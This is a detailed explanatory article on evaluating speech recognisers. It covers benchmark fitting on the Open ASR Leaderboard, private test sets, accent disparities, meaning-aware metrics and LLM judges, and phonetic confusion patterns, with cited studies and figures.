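They first counted how often each model reproduced the flagged errors in VoxPopuli. The six models with the lowest WER on that benchmark, between 5.4% and 5.8%, reproduced 18% to 30% of them. Every model with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%, and Whisper Large v3 only 2%. The six models reproduced 38% to 52% of the errors that human annotators had identified.

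Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird's *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, a joint post with Hugging Face, gives a clear example of the pattern. A speaker says "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference transcript omits "Thank you", and so did six of the 11 models. Five models still omitted the words when a synthetic copy of the speaker's voice read the same sentence. Only one omitted them when the synthetic voice was copied from a parliamentary speaker recorded after the models were trained, and all 11 included them when the voice was a generic synthetic one.

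The change of voice, with the words kept the same, is evidence that a model doesn't omit such courtesies simply because it has learned to tidy up speeches. Real recordings from the European Parliament in June 2026 mostly support the same conclusion. On those recordings, Cohere's rate of reproducing reference errors fell from 30% to 12% and Canary Qwen's from 23% to 15%. But the rate for Phi-4, a Microsoft model, stayed at 19%, so its behaviour may be a more general habit.

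The researchers then silenced spoken numbers and checked whether the models output them anyway. On LibriSpeech, the strongest models recovered about 40% of the missing numbers. In an example from the joint post, one of the 11 models supplied the silenced year in "2011 draft budget". A single success proves little because a model can sometimes predict a number from the surrounding words.

To separate guesses based on language from clues in the sound, the researchers calculated

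λ(r) = [log p(r | x) − log p(r | x₀)] / |r|.

Here r is the missing number, x is the recording with that number silenced, x₀ is the same recording made completely silent, and |r| is the number of characters in r. A positive value means the remaining sound made the right number more likely. For Cohere's model, the average was 1.52 on the original recordings, 0.92 in voices copied from newly recorded parliamentary speakers, and 0.54 in a generic voice. For a four-digit year, a value of 1.52 means the remaining sound made the right year about 440 times as likely, and 0.54 means about nine times as likely.

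The sentences were identical, so the voice or recording must have affected the results. Whisper's value rose with the generic voice, which suggests that synthetic speech was not simply harder to use. But when the researchers counted the numbers recovered, the gap between original recordings and copies of new speakers was statistically clear for only two models, Cohere's and Canary Qwen.

The last test used spellings that sound alike. VoxPopuli's references contain "Mr" and LibriSpeech's contain "Mister", while different LibriSpeech books use "any one" or "anyone". For each pair, the researchers measured how often a model matched the reference for each spelling and took the lower of the two rates. A model that always writes the same spelling scores 0%, and one that chooses at random scores about 50% at best. Six models scored significantly above 50% on "Mr" and "Mister", and eight did so on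 "any one" and "anyone".

The "Mr" result is strong evidence that a model can tell the two benchmarks apart, although this skill does not improve its leaderboard score, because normalisation turns "Mr" into "mister". The evidence from "any one" is weaker, because old-fashioned wording elsewhere in the sentence could also lead a model to use the older spelling.

Surrounding audio can affect how often a model reproduces errors in the reference transcripts. Adding eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of a VoxPopuli clip cut Cohere's rate of reproduced errors from 30% to 6%, while adding more VoxPopuli audio left it unchanged. The models often still detect the words they leave out. In one set of clips where the reference omitted the opening "thank you", Phi-4 never transcribed it but included it in 61% of its Spanish translations of the same audio.

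None of this proves that a developer trained a model on the test recordings. VoxPopuli and LibriSpeech also have public training sets with similar voices, rooms and transcription habits, and a model can legitimately learn those habits from them. In the common version of VoxPopuli, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training set, but the six models reproduced no more errors for those speakers (22%) than for the others (26%). Developers can also fit a benchmark without training on it, by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

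Lebryk and colleagues do not identify a cause. They note that most of the affected models were trained on less than a million hours of speech, whereas Qwen3-ASR, which showed the behaviour only mildly, was trained on 40 million. This is a correlation among a handful of models that differ in many other ways.

As a rough estimate, if 3% of VoxPopuli's reference words are wrong and Cohere's model reproduces 30% of those errors, its error rate on that test set falls by about 0.9 percentage points, while Whisper's falls by less than 0.1. The difference is about 0.1 points when spread over the eight test sets in the March average. That equals the gap between first and third place in the rankings but is only a twentieth of Cohere's lead over Whisper. The estimate covers only reference errors in one dataset, so the total advantage from fitting could be larger.

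This can also affect measurements of attacks on public test audio. White noise at an SNR of 10 dB barely changed overall WER, but it cut Canary Qwen's rate of reproduced errors from 22% to 3%, while Cohere's stayed at 29%. For some models, a small rise in WER under a perturbation could therefore reflect both ordinary recognition errors and the loss of a benchmark-specific advantage.

### Private test data

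In May 2026, the leaderboard's maintainers added recordings that developers cannot download. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes 11 sets of scripted and conversational English, about 30 hours in all, from the data companies Appen and DataoceanAI. The speakers have American, Australian, British, Canadian and Indian accents. Hugging Face runs the evaluations and publishes only averages, so that developers cannot tune a model to one supplier or accent. After the Hume study, Hugging Face also added a tab showing how often each model reproduces VoxPopuli's errors and switches spelling to suit a dataset.

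Scores on the private data were worse. Appen lists Qwen3-ASR 1.7B as the best at launch, with an average WER of 8.46%, compared with 5.76% on the public sets in March. Zoom Scribe v1 had 9.12%, compared with 5.47%. When Appen added the private results to the public average, Zoom's system rose from fourth place to first and the previous leader dropped one place.

Appen interprets these shifts as a sign that some public scores overstate how well models generalise. That may be true, but the private sets also contain a different mix of accents and more conversation. A model could do worse on them because it is weaker on that kind of speech, even if it was not fitted to the public tests. Comparing public and newly recorded speech from the same source, as Lebryk and colleagues did, separates the two explanations better.

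The two companies that supplied the private test sets also sell training data to the developers whose models the leaderboard ranks, as the researcher Wei Chu pointed out in a comment on the announcement. Hugging Face had asked them not to sell the test recordings, but it concedes that training on similar material from the same supplier could still help a model. It used two suppliers to limit this advantage and at first left the private sets out of the default average. Boson AI's August card refers to "default" private datasets, so that policy may have changed.

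Keeping test sets private also prevents outside researchers from checking them for errors. They found the errors in VoxPopuli because they could listen to the recordings and read the references. For the private sets, they have to trust the suppliers' checks.

### Differences between speakers

An average WER can be low while some speakers get poor results. If 90% of the words in a test come from speakers with a WER of 5%, and 10% from speakers with a WER of 20%, the pooled WER is 6.5%.

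*Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) showed how large such a gap could be. The researchers tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers in the United States. The average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large for identical phrases, which suggests that it came from how the systems handled the sound rather than from differences in vocabulary or grammar. All five systems are now old, so the figures do not describe current products.

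The interviews with Black speakers came from CORAAL, a collection of African American speech that is now part of the leaderboard's test on long recordings. A model's score on CORAAL does not show whether a gap remains, because the leaderboard has no matching interviews with white speakers. The private data allow a comparison between American and other accents, but the "other" group combines Australian, British, Canadian and Indian speakers. A recogniser could do very well on Canadian English and poorly on Indian English and still have a respectable average.

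The size of the gap also depends on how researchers group speakers. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), Hume's own benchmark, divides English accents in three ways: native, second-language and foreign; native and non-native; and standard American and everything else. A speaker from Glasgow counts as native in the first two groupings but shares a group with foreign learners in the third. If a recogniser makes many errors on Scottish accents, those errors raise the WER of the native group in the first two groupings and of the non-standard group in the third.

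## Whether word error rate tracks meaning

WER counts every word error equally. If somebody says "set an alarm for 7 am", the transcripts "set a alarm for 7 am" and "cancel an alarm for 7 am" each have one wrong word in six, a WER of 16.7%. The first has a slip in grammar, but the second would cancel the alarm. *Evaluating User Perception of Speech Recognition System Quality with Semantic Distance Metric* (Kim, Le and colleagues, 2021) uses this pair to explain why WER can be a poor guide to quality.

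An error that reverses a sentence's meaning can also raise WER less than several harmless ones. In *SMART* (2026), Gu, Wang and colleagues compare two recognisers' transcripts of a line from a TED talk: "There are no new memories added; you have not changed the story." One transcript omits "not" and has a WER of 8.3%. The other has every word right but begins with "Uh, well", which gives it a WER of 16.7%. Whisper's normalisation rules would delete the "uh", leaving both transcripts at 8.3%. But normalisation can only remove harmless differences, so it cannot make the missing "not" count for more.

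The objection that WER ignores how much each error changes the meaning is plainly right about single sentences. Whether it matters for a whole test set depends on whether recognisers differ in the share of their errors that distort meaning. If that share were about the same for every recogniser, the one with the lowest WER would also distort meaning least, so weighting all errors equally would do little harm to comparisons.

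### Measures that take account of meaning

The smallest change to WER is to give each word a weight. Weighted WER is the total weight of the errors divided by the total weight of the reference. Suppose "set", "alarm", "7" and "am" each have a weight of 3, and "an" and "for" have a weight of zero. Transcribing "set" as "cancel" then adds 3/12, or 25%, to the weighted WER, while transcribing "an" as "a" adds nothing. Several published versions give extra weight to names. However, somebody has to choose the weights. A substitution also involves two words, and it is unclear which of them should determine the weight of the error, a problem McCowan and colleagues raised in 2005.

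SemDist, which Kim, Arora and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Semantic Distance*, compares whole sentences. A language model converts the reference and the hypothesis into two vectors, r and h, arranged so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The distance is

SemDist = 1 − (r · h) / (|r| |h|),

which is 0 when the vectors point the same way. Multiplied by 1,000 for readability, it is 0.7 for "set a alarm" and 38.0 for "cancel an alarm".

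BERTScore uses a language model to give each token a vector that depends on the words around it. It then pairs every token in the hypothesis with the most similar token in the reference and averages the similarities to get P. It does the same starting from the reference to get R. The score is 2PR/(P + R), and higher is better.

To measure entity match, an evaluator marks the values that matter in advance, such as dates, file paths and phone numbers, and counts how many of them the transcript preserves. Most of the sentence does not affect the score.

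An evaluator can also use an LLM as a judge, either to choose the better of two transcripts or to grade the errors in one. SMART splits the two texts into matching segments and prompts the LLM with a fixed set of questions about each difference, giving the ten utterances before and after as context. Fixed rules then use the answers to label each segment consequential or inconsequential, and only errors in consequential segments count. In the TED example, the missing "not" still counts as an 8.3% error, while "Uh, well" doesn't count.

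Other tests check only whether the transcript preserves the speaker's intent. One method runs the transcript through a language-understanding system and checks whether it extracts the right intent and slots. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition with Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation*, instead ask an LLM to judge, yes or no, whether the transcript keeps the meaning needed to carry out the request. "Let's open the window?" passes as a transcript of "Um, let's maybe just open the window?", despite a WER of 42.9%. "Try Kunthreesir to get the transcript!" has a WER of only 16.7% but fails because it garbles "Qwen3-ASR", the name of a recogniser.

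### What readers prefer

HATS-en, a dataset published in September 2026, tests these measures against the preferences of English readers. For *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (2026), Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues ran four recognisers on clean LibriSpeech audiobook recordings and made 1,000 comparisons from the output, each containing a reference transcript and two different recogniser transcripts. The 119 annotators did not hear the audio and had to choose the recogniser transcript that better preserved the meaning, read more fluently and was easier to understand.

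Annotators often disagreed. They were unanimous on 48.1% of the comparisons, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.31. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested the measures on the unanimous items alone. Annotators had chosen the transcript with the lower WER in 75.5% of these items and the one with the lower CER in 86.3%, a statistically significant difference. The best version of SemDist scored higher than CER, but not significantly (p = 0.24), and no version of BERTScore beat CER.

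The filtering is reasonable because no measure can match annotators who disagree with one another, but it means the percentages describe only the easier half of the comparisons. Because the instructions combined meaning with fluency and ease of reading, the annotators' choices reflect their overall preference, not meaning alone. A reader may prefer a transcript with a recognisable misspelling to one with a wrong but correctly spelled word, and CER also gives the misspelling a better score.

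An earlier French dataset built in the same way shows how much the filtering matters. Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models*, report these results, in which a tie means that both transcripts had the same score:

| Measure | Matched readers, unanimous pairs | Ties, unanimous pairs | Matched readers, all pairs |
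|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 63% | 23% | 49% |
| CER | 77% | 17% | 60% |
| BERTScore | 80% | 0% | 65% |
| SemDist, best encoder model | 90% | 0% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 94% | – | 79% |

WER scored the wrong transcript as better in only 14% of the unanimous pairs. Most of its shortfall came from ties, which are common when two short sentences contain one or two errors each. Ties matter a lot when choosing between two versions of a sentence, but much less when averaging over thousands of sentences.

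When people rate single transcripts, SemDist has a clearer advantage and CER does much worse. Kim, Le and colleagues at Meta had annotators listen to 36,000 recordings of dictation and voice commands and rate each transcript on a four-step scale from exact match to nonsense. Across 71,000 ratings, the correlation with the annotators' judgement was 0.14 for CER, 0.36 for WER and 0.59 for the best version of SemDist. SemDist alone explained 35% of the variation in ratings, and WER alone explained 12%. Together they explained 36%, so WER added almost nothing to SemDist. Nearly two thirds of the variation remained unexplained.

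Sharma and colleagues recommend that researchers report CER by default, even for English. The Meta ratings are a reason for caution, because they come from different kinds of speech and a different task, and CER does much worse than WER on them. HATS-en covers only audiobooks.

### Errors that change a clinician's understanding

Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, tested meaning more directly than preferences do. They used 298 patient utterances from real follow-up calls after cataract surgery and from mock general-practice consultations. Two ophthalmologists compared what the patient had said with a commercial recogniser's transcript, and judged whether reading only the transcript would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. The ophthalmologists could answer no, yes with minimal clinical impact, or yes with significant clinical impact.

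In one consultation, a doctor asked whether the patient's lips were swelling and throat closing up, which can be signs of a severe allergic reaction. The patient began "Not throat, but I can", which the recogniser transcribed as "not so but i can". The WER was 11.8%, and the clinicians rated the impact as significant. Another patient, asked about nausea and vomiting, answered "been feeling fine actually", which became "it's sitting fine actually". The WER was 33.3%, but the clinicians saw no impact. The first transcript was more dangerous, but it scored better on all 28 automatic measures in the study, including the semantic ones.

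The researchers chose that pair to illustrate the problem. They also calculated Kendall's correlation between each measure and the clinicians' labels for 278 of the utterances. Kendall's correlation compares two rankings, where 1 means they agree perfectly, 0 means they have no relationship, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The table omits the sign because it depends only on whether a high score is good or bad.

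| Family | Examples | Strength of correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | WER, CER, a weighted WER | 0.21 to 0.23 |
| Overlapping sequences of words or characters | BLEU, ROUGE, chrF | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Learned semantic measures | BERTScore, sentence similarity, entailment | 0.22 to 0.42 |

WER had the weakest correlation in its family, at 0.21, but the weighted version and BERTScore both reached only 0.23. The highest correlation, 0.42, came from a small model that estimates whether each of the two sentences follows from the other (entailment). Entailment is better suited than similarity to catching a missing "not", because sentences with opposite meanings can share nearly all their words.

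The team's choice of utterances probably lowered all these correlations. They left out every perfect transcript, for which both the WER and the clinical impact are zero, and added some transcripts with a high WER, so the average WER was about 50%. The study is therefore good evidence that WER is a poor guide to which of two faulty transcripts is worse. It is weaker evidence that WER is a poor way to compare recognisers, because some recognisers produce many more faulty transcripts than others.

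Ellis and colleagues then built a judge from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They refined its instructions automatically, using 248 of the labelled examples, and tested it on the other 50. It matched the clinicians' agreed label on 90% of them, with a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 96%. The two clinicians' original labels matched the agreed ones 94% and 80% of the time, but the same two clinicians set the agreed labels, so the comparison favours them over the judge. They had agreed on 79% of the full set before discussing their differences.

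Fifty examples from two kinds of consultation are too few to certify a judge for medical use. Agreement beyond chance also depended heavily on the model. Over five runs with the same instructions, it was 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 0.46 for GPT-5 and 0.45 for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team had refined the instructions for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave it an advantage. Newer models may do better.

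### Whether the task succeeds

A voice assistant can succeed with an imperfect transcript if the important words are correct. Wang, Acero and Chelba (2003), in *Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy*, showed that a recogniser that makes more word errors can lead to better understanding. They tested two versions of their recogniser on 469 spoken requests for air travel information. One used an ordinary language model, which predicts each word from the two before it. The other used a model of how people phrase such requests, with slots for details such as the departure city. They repeated the experiment with an acoustic model trained on the same kind of speech.

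| | First recogniser, ordinary model | First recogniser, request model | Better acoustic model, ordinary model | Better acoustic model, request model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 8.2% | 12.0% | 6.0% | 7.6% |
| Wrong task | 7.9% | 5.6% | 6.8% | 3.8% |
| Slot errors | 11.6% | 9.8% | 9.0% | 8.8% |

The request model's mistakes tended to be harmless. It turned "a flight that flies from Memphis" into "a flight the flights from Memphis", which kept the departure city. The ordinary model turned "Alaska airlines" into "last the airlines", which lost the airline's name.

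Understanding improved because the request model, which also served as the understanding stage, steered the recogniser towards sentences that this stage could interpret. The extra word errors did not cause the improvement. With the better acoustic model, the request model's advantage on slots almost disappeared, although its advantage on tasks did not. Wang and colleagues suggest that slot errors follow WER more closely when WER is low.

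Kim, Arora and colleagues held WER fixed at 6.16% and varied the kind of error in short voice commands. A language-understanding system identified the wrong intent in 3.8% of commands when the errors were mostly harmless, such as an added "a" or two words in the wrong order, and in 5.7% when random words were substituted or inserted. They made both sets artificially, and real recognisers are unlikely to differ so neatly. In the later Meta study, the correlation with intent errors was 0.33 for WER and 0.38 at best for SemDist. The gap between the two metrics was much larger when they were compared with annotators' ratings. The commands averaged 2.4 words, so almost any wrong word was likely to matter.

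Over many conversations, WER tracks success. Sanders, Le and Garofolo (2002), in *Effects of Word Error Rate in the DARPA Communicator Data*, analysed phone calls in which people planned trips with eight automated systems. In the 2000 data, for every ten-percentage-point rise in WER, the share of calls that completed the task fell by about nine points. In 2001 it fell by under seven points, which they attribute to better strategies for coping with errors. The relationship held even at high error rates, where they had expected a sudden collapse. But WER accounted for only 11% to 12% of the variation between calls, and systems differed in success even on sets of calls with the same average WER.

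Current recognisers with similar WERs can also differ sharply in how well they preserve important details. Voice Code Bench, which joined the Open ASR Leaderboard on 2 December 2026, contains 300 recordings of workplace speech with 1,482 marked values, such as command-line flags, file paths and phone numbers. Zhong and Bezzam (2026) report in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* that Whisper Large v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both had a WER near 10%, but Whisper preserved 87.3% of the values and Parakeet 78.8%, a difference of about 126 values. The two models were picked from a long list, so the result shows that such a gap can occur, but not how common it is.

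Gu and colleagues ranked seven recognisers by an error rate that counts English words and Chinese characters, then ranked them again after removing the errors SMART had labelled inconsequential. Only the top two changed places. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-Filetrans had a lower rate than Doubao Filetrans when all errors were counted (9.64% against 11.13%), but a higher one when only consequential errors were counted (3.60% against 3.42%). Both rankings are based on many of the same errors, so some similarity is inevitable.

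Counting utterances instead of words changed the order much more. Whisper Large v3 had the highest error rate of the seven systems, 24.4%, while SenseVoice's was only 11.9%. But 82.7% of SenseVoice's utterances contained a consequential error, compared with 75.6% of Whisper's. Whisper's errors were probably concentrated in fewer utterances.

### The judges' own errors

Measures that use an LLM can misjudge meaning too. Gu and colleagues had five people label each of 600 differences between references and transcripts, and took the majority view as correct. An LLM asked directly for a verdict missed 27% of the consequential errors, and 24% of the differences it flagged were harmless. SMART's structured questions reduced these figures to 17% and 14%. Even with the most favourable threshold, 79% of the differences BERTScore flagged were harmless.

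SMART's reported rate of consequential errors could change substantially depending on which LLM is the judge. Gu and colleagues conclude that SMART is relatively insensitive to this choice, because four models had similar F1 scores, a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms. However, GPT-5.5 missed more errors and GPT-5.6 Luna raised more false alarms, although their scores were almost identical (0.795 and 0.792). The published figures imply that Luna flagged nearly 50% more differences than GPT-5.5 on the same transcripts. A gap of 0.18 percentage points between two recognisers is therefore too small to rely on.

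Repeating the question reduces a judge's random mistakes but does not remove a bias that it shows every time. Jiang and colleagues query their judge in three rounds, each time with the two texts in both orders, and take a majority vote. On 120 utterances, its verdicts correlated with the average human judgement at 0.83 to 0.90, slightly higher than those of individual experts.

Research on LLM judges outside speech recognition has found both kinds of error. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge repeated its verdict 86% of the time, while different judges agreed on 76% of items. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) covers 21 models and 541,000 judgements, and reports that highly consistent judges often have a severe bias towards answers in a particular position. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats accuracy, resistance to bias, and independence of errors between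 judges as separate properties to test. Accuracy also varies with model size. On the unanimous French pairs, the smallest model Bañeras-Roux and colleagues tried matched readers 50% of the time, which is chance level.

An LLM judge can also make a system look better when it is part of the system's own test. Jiang and colleagues simulated users who corrected transcripts by voice. After ten rounds, the share of GigaSpeech utterances that failed their meaning test fell from 21.5% to 3.5%, while WER fell only from 11.9% to 10.4%. They take this as evidence that WER understates the benefit of correction, which is probably true. But once the judge accepted an utterance, the simulation counted it as correct in every later round, so the failure rate could not rise. The same LLM also wrote the corrections, made the edits and judged the results.

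### The case for keeping word error rate

WER takes very little computation, and anyone who uses the same transcripts and the same normalisation and alignment rules will get the same number. It doesn't require a language model, so the score doesn't depend on which errors a model treats as important. McCowan and colleagues wanted a measure to be direct, objective, easy to interpret, and adjustable to the words and errors that matter in a given application. They accept that WER is direct and objective but criticise it on the other two requirements. WER gives every word error equal weight, which may be appropriate for dictation.

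The semantic measures are less standardised than their names suggest. In *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation*, Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that SemDist built on Qwen3.5-27B matched French readers 59% of the time when it used the last token's vector, and 77% when it averaged the vectors of all the tokens. With the best model, it reached 90%. A published SemDist score means little unless the model and the method of combining token vectors are also reported. A distance of 0.02 is also harder to interpret than two wrong words in a hundred.

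These advantages justify reporting WER, but not relying on it alone. A large difference in WER usually indicates a difference in usefulness, and the Meta annotators typically considered transcripts with a WER above 50% nonsense. WER is a poor basis for choosing between recognisers with similar scores, and an even worse one when a single word decides the outcome, as in an attack that changes "lock" to "unlock". In that case, counting correct intents or preserved values is a better test, and it needs no LLM judge if the system returns an intent that the evaluator can compare with a known answer.

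Voice Code Bench needs a language model as a judge because a speaker's "dash dash dry run" and the written "--dry-run" are the same value. Zhong and Bezzam use a fixed version of an openly available model, Qwen3.8-27B, and publish the scoring code, so other people can reproduce the score, though the judge may still get some verdicts wrong. The leaderboard also shows WER, which researchers can still compare if the judge turns out to favour one style of transcript.

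## Why similar sounds and varied phrasing cause errors

Recognition errors are seldom random. A recogniser is much more likely to mistake "hall" for "whole", which shares most of its sounds, than for "garden". Researchers measured which sounds people confuse long before machines could transcribe a conversation, and those results still explain many machine errors. A voice assistant can also fail when its transcript is perfect, if somebody words a request in a way its designers did not foresee.

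### How consonants differ

Phoneticians describe a consonant by three properties. Voicing is the vocal-fold vibration that "b" has and "p" lacks. Place of articulation is where the speaker closes or narrows the mouth. This is at the lips for "p" and "b", just behind the upper teeth for "t" and "d", and further back for "k" and "g". Manner is how the air flows out. A stop such as "t" blocks the air and then releases it, a fricative such as "s" forces it through a narrow gap, and a nasal such as "m" lets it out through the nose. So "b" differs from "p" only in voicing, from "d" only in place and from "m" only in manner.

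Miller and Nicely (1955), in *An Analysis of Perceptual Confusions Among Some English Consonants*, measured how well listeners can detect each property over a bad connection. Five women took turns reading out nonsense syllables, each a consonant followed by "ah", while the other four wrote down what they heard, guessing if necessary. The researchers added noise or filtered out part of the frequency range, and collected 4,000 answers on 16 consonants in each of 17 conditions. They used a table called a confusion matrix to count how often listeners mistook each consonant for each of the others.

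The matrix below comes from a smaller test with only the six stops, at an SNR of −12 dB. Each row is a spoken consonant, and each column shows the percentage of answers in which listeners wrote that letter. Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Spoken | Wrote p | Wrote t | Wrote k | Wrote b | Wrote d | Wrote g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 37% | 18% | 36% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
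| t | 25% | 34% | 35% | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| k | 27% | 28% | 40% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| b | 4% | 3% | 3% | 68% | 14% | 8% |
| d | 1% | 1% | 1% | 13% | 53% | 31% |
| g | 1% | 4% | 3% | 15% | 48% | 31% |

The listeners chose the right consonant only 44% of the time, but 94% of their answers had the right voicing. They could tell that a sound was "p", "t" or "k", but could barely tell which. When the speaker said "g", they wrote "d" more often than "g".

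The same pattern held across the full set of 16 consonants. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, listeners identified voicing correctly 99% of the time and place of articulation 77% of the time. Miller and Nicely estimated that people can still make out voicing and nasality in noise about 18 dB stronger than the noise that hides place. They set the speech level by the vowel, which is louder than the consonant, so the signal-to-noise ratios for the consonants themselves were lower than those reported.

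The errors listeners made depended on which frequencies the researchers removed. Without those above 1,200 Hz, listeners identified 57% of the consonants. They got voicing right 97% of the time and place of articulation 65%, so they made predictable mistakes, which a listener can often repair from context. Without the frequencies below 2,000 Hz, they identified 51% of the consonants, but accuracy on voicing fell to 80% and the errors scattered almost at random, giving little hint of the original sound.

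The exact figures for English can vary between experiments. In *50 Years Late*, Lovitt and Allen repeated part of the noise experiment in 2005 and found similarities, but also significant differences in how much information about each property got through.

Recognisers do not always make the same mistakes as people. In *SimPhon Speech Test* (2025), a recogniser standing in for a listener with normal hearing confused "t" with "d" and "b" with "p" in moderate noise. Miller and Nicely's listeners seldom made such voicing errors. The recogniser was transcribing whole words, so the two experiments are not directly comparable, but the contrast is a reason to test recognisers themselves rather than rely on human results.

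### Letters, minimal pairs and homophones

The spoken names of the letters B, D, E, P and T all end in the same "ee" vowel, which is the loudest part but doesn't distinguish them. They differ in a brief consonant at the start. If noise hides that consonant completely, they all sound like E. If noise hides only the place of articulation, B sounds like D and P sounds like T.

In an ordinary sentence, the other words help to identify one that is unclear. A booking code or a car's number plate lacks this context because any letter can follow any other. Miller and Nicely remark that with isolated words, numerals or call letters, "a miss is as good as a mile". A spelling alphabet adds the missing redundancy. "Bravo", "Delta", "Echo", "Papa" and "Tango" differ in their vowels and in several consonants, so noise has to obscure several sounds before one word is mistaken for another.

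A minimal pair is two words that differ in a single phoneme, which can be a consonant ("pin" and "bin") or a vowel ("sheep" and "ship"). *You Sound a Little Tense* (2025) tested Whisper on 72 synthetic phrases containing words from vowel pairs, where nothing else in the phrase indicated which vowel was right. With the ordinary synthetic voice, Whisper got 21.4% of the target words wrong, compared with the 5% to 10% the researchers expected. In 71% of those errors, it transcribed the other word in the pair. The sample is small, but the result shows how much of a recogniser's usual accuracy depends on context.

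Homophones are the extreme case of similar sounds. "Two", "too" and "to" can sound identical, so a speech recogniser can only tell them apart by the surrounding words.

### When expectation outweighs sound

Context can also overrule a sound that the microphone picked up fairly well. Suppose somebody in a noisy kitchen asks for a timer of "fifteen minutes". "Fifteen" and "fifty" begin alike and differ mainly in stress and in the final "n", which noise can hide. The rule given earlier multiplies how well the sound fits each word by how probable the word was beforehand. With invented but plausible numbers, it gives:

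| Word | Fit with the sound, P(X \| W) | Prior probability, P(W) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| fifteen | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| fifty | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

The recogniser writes "fifty", although the sound favoured "fifteen". The prior favours "fifty" by 2.5 to 1, so the sound would have to favour "fifteen" by more than that to win, and here it does so by only 1.5 to 1. (Other words account for the remaining 0.3 of the prior.)

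Many recognisers also weight the language model by replacing P(W) with P(W)^λ. In this example, the two words tie when 2.5^λ = 1.5, or when λ is about 0.44. A recogniser with a lower λ writes "fifteen", and one with a higher λ writes "fifty". Changing this one setting, which has nothing to do with sound, can therefore change the number transcribed from the same recording.

Using the prior still makes sense because, if the probabilities are accurate, choosing the larger product gives the fewest errors over many requests. It works less well if the training text differs from what users say.

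Current end-to-end models can behave in the same way, although they do not keep the two factors in separate tables. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports that when the encoder's vectors barely distinguish between candidate transcripts, the output depends increasingly on the LLM's own word probabilities. The result can be a fluent sentence with little basis in the recording.

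### Which words are hard to recognise

In *Which words are hard to recognize?*, Goldwater, Jurafsky and Manning (2010) looked for the causes of errors in 72 telephone conversations, with 144 speakers and about 76,000 words. They used transcripts from two leading research systems of the time, from SRI and Cambridge, which had WERs of 18.8% and 17.0% respectively. To calculate an error rate for each spoken word, they assigned each substitution or deletion to the word affected and divided each insertion between the neighbouring words.

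Rare words had far more errors than common ones, and so did words that were unlikely after the two words before them. Errors were also more common in fast speech and very short words. Words at the start of a speaker's turn had an error rate of 21.0% in the SRI system, against an average of 18.2%. The rate reached 32.2% for words just before one that the speaker broke off, and 28.4% for the early words in a repetition, such as the first "the" in "the the". Words before an "um" also had more errors once the researchers allowed for how long each word lasted. The raw error rates showed no clear difference near an "um" because people stretch the words around a hesitation, and longer words are easier to recognise.

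Having many similar-sounding neighbours barely affected a word's error rate, because in most sentences the context rules out all but one of the candidates. Errors came from what Goldwater and colleagues call doubly confusable pairs, which are words that sound alike and also fit the same sentences. "They ask him" and "they asked him" are both good English and sound nearly the same in quick speech. "Him" and "them", and "than" and "and", cause similar errors. "Fifteen" and "fifty" also fit this description, since either word makes sense in almost any sentence that contains the other.

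Much of the variation remained unexplained. Even after the analysis accounted for word choice, hesitations, pitch, loudness and speed, who was speaking had more influence than any other single factor. The same speakers tended to have high error rates in both systems (correlation 0.92). Some apparent errors were faults in the reference transcripts. "Yup" and "yep" had the highest estimated error of all words because transcribers spelled them inconsistently.

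### What has changed in current models

Doubly confusable pairs are still common. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues streamed 106 dictated English messages to 11 recognisers in October and November 2026. Near-misses such as "request" for "requests", together with numbers in the wrong format, made up 33% to 50% of the substituted words, depending on the system. One person read all the messages, so the shares could differ for other voices. *Phonologically Informed Tokenization for German Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that swaps among "der", "die" and "und" ("the", "the" and "and") were the most common substitutions with all 18 ways of dividing words into tokens. These words are short, frequent and usually unstressed.

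The hardest sounds have not changed much either. *Phonetic Error Analysis of Raw Waveform Acoustic Models* (2026) compares three versions of a recogniser, each more capable than the last. The number of errors fell, but stops and fricatives were still the most likely to replace each other, as were vowels and vowel-like sounds. *PEDBench* (2026), a test of whether speech models can detect mispronunciations, reports that current models still struggle to tell "th" from "f". Miller and Nicely listed the same pair among the hardest for people to distinguish, and suspected that listeners normally rely on context and the speaker's lips. *PEDBench* likewise suggests adding video.

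The mix of errors shifts as models improve. *PiDA* (2026), a study of Vietnamese speech translation, sorts two recognisers' substitution errors by cause. PhoWhisper had a WER of 8.62% on the recordings, and the older wav2vec 2.0 model had 15.26%.

| Cause of the substitution | wav2vec 2.0 | PhoWhisper | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign terms outside the vocabulary | 3,053 | 2,612 | −14% |
| Confused vowels | 1,627 | 566 | −65% |
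| Confused consonants | 1,423 | 447 | −69% |
| Confused tones | 388 | 175 | −55% |
| No similarity in sound | 803 | 533 | −34% |

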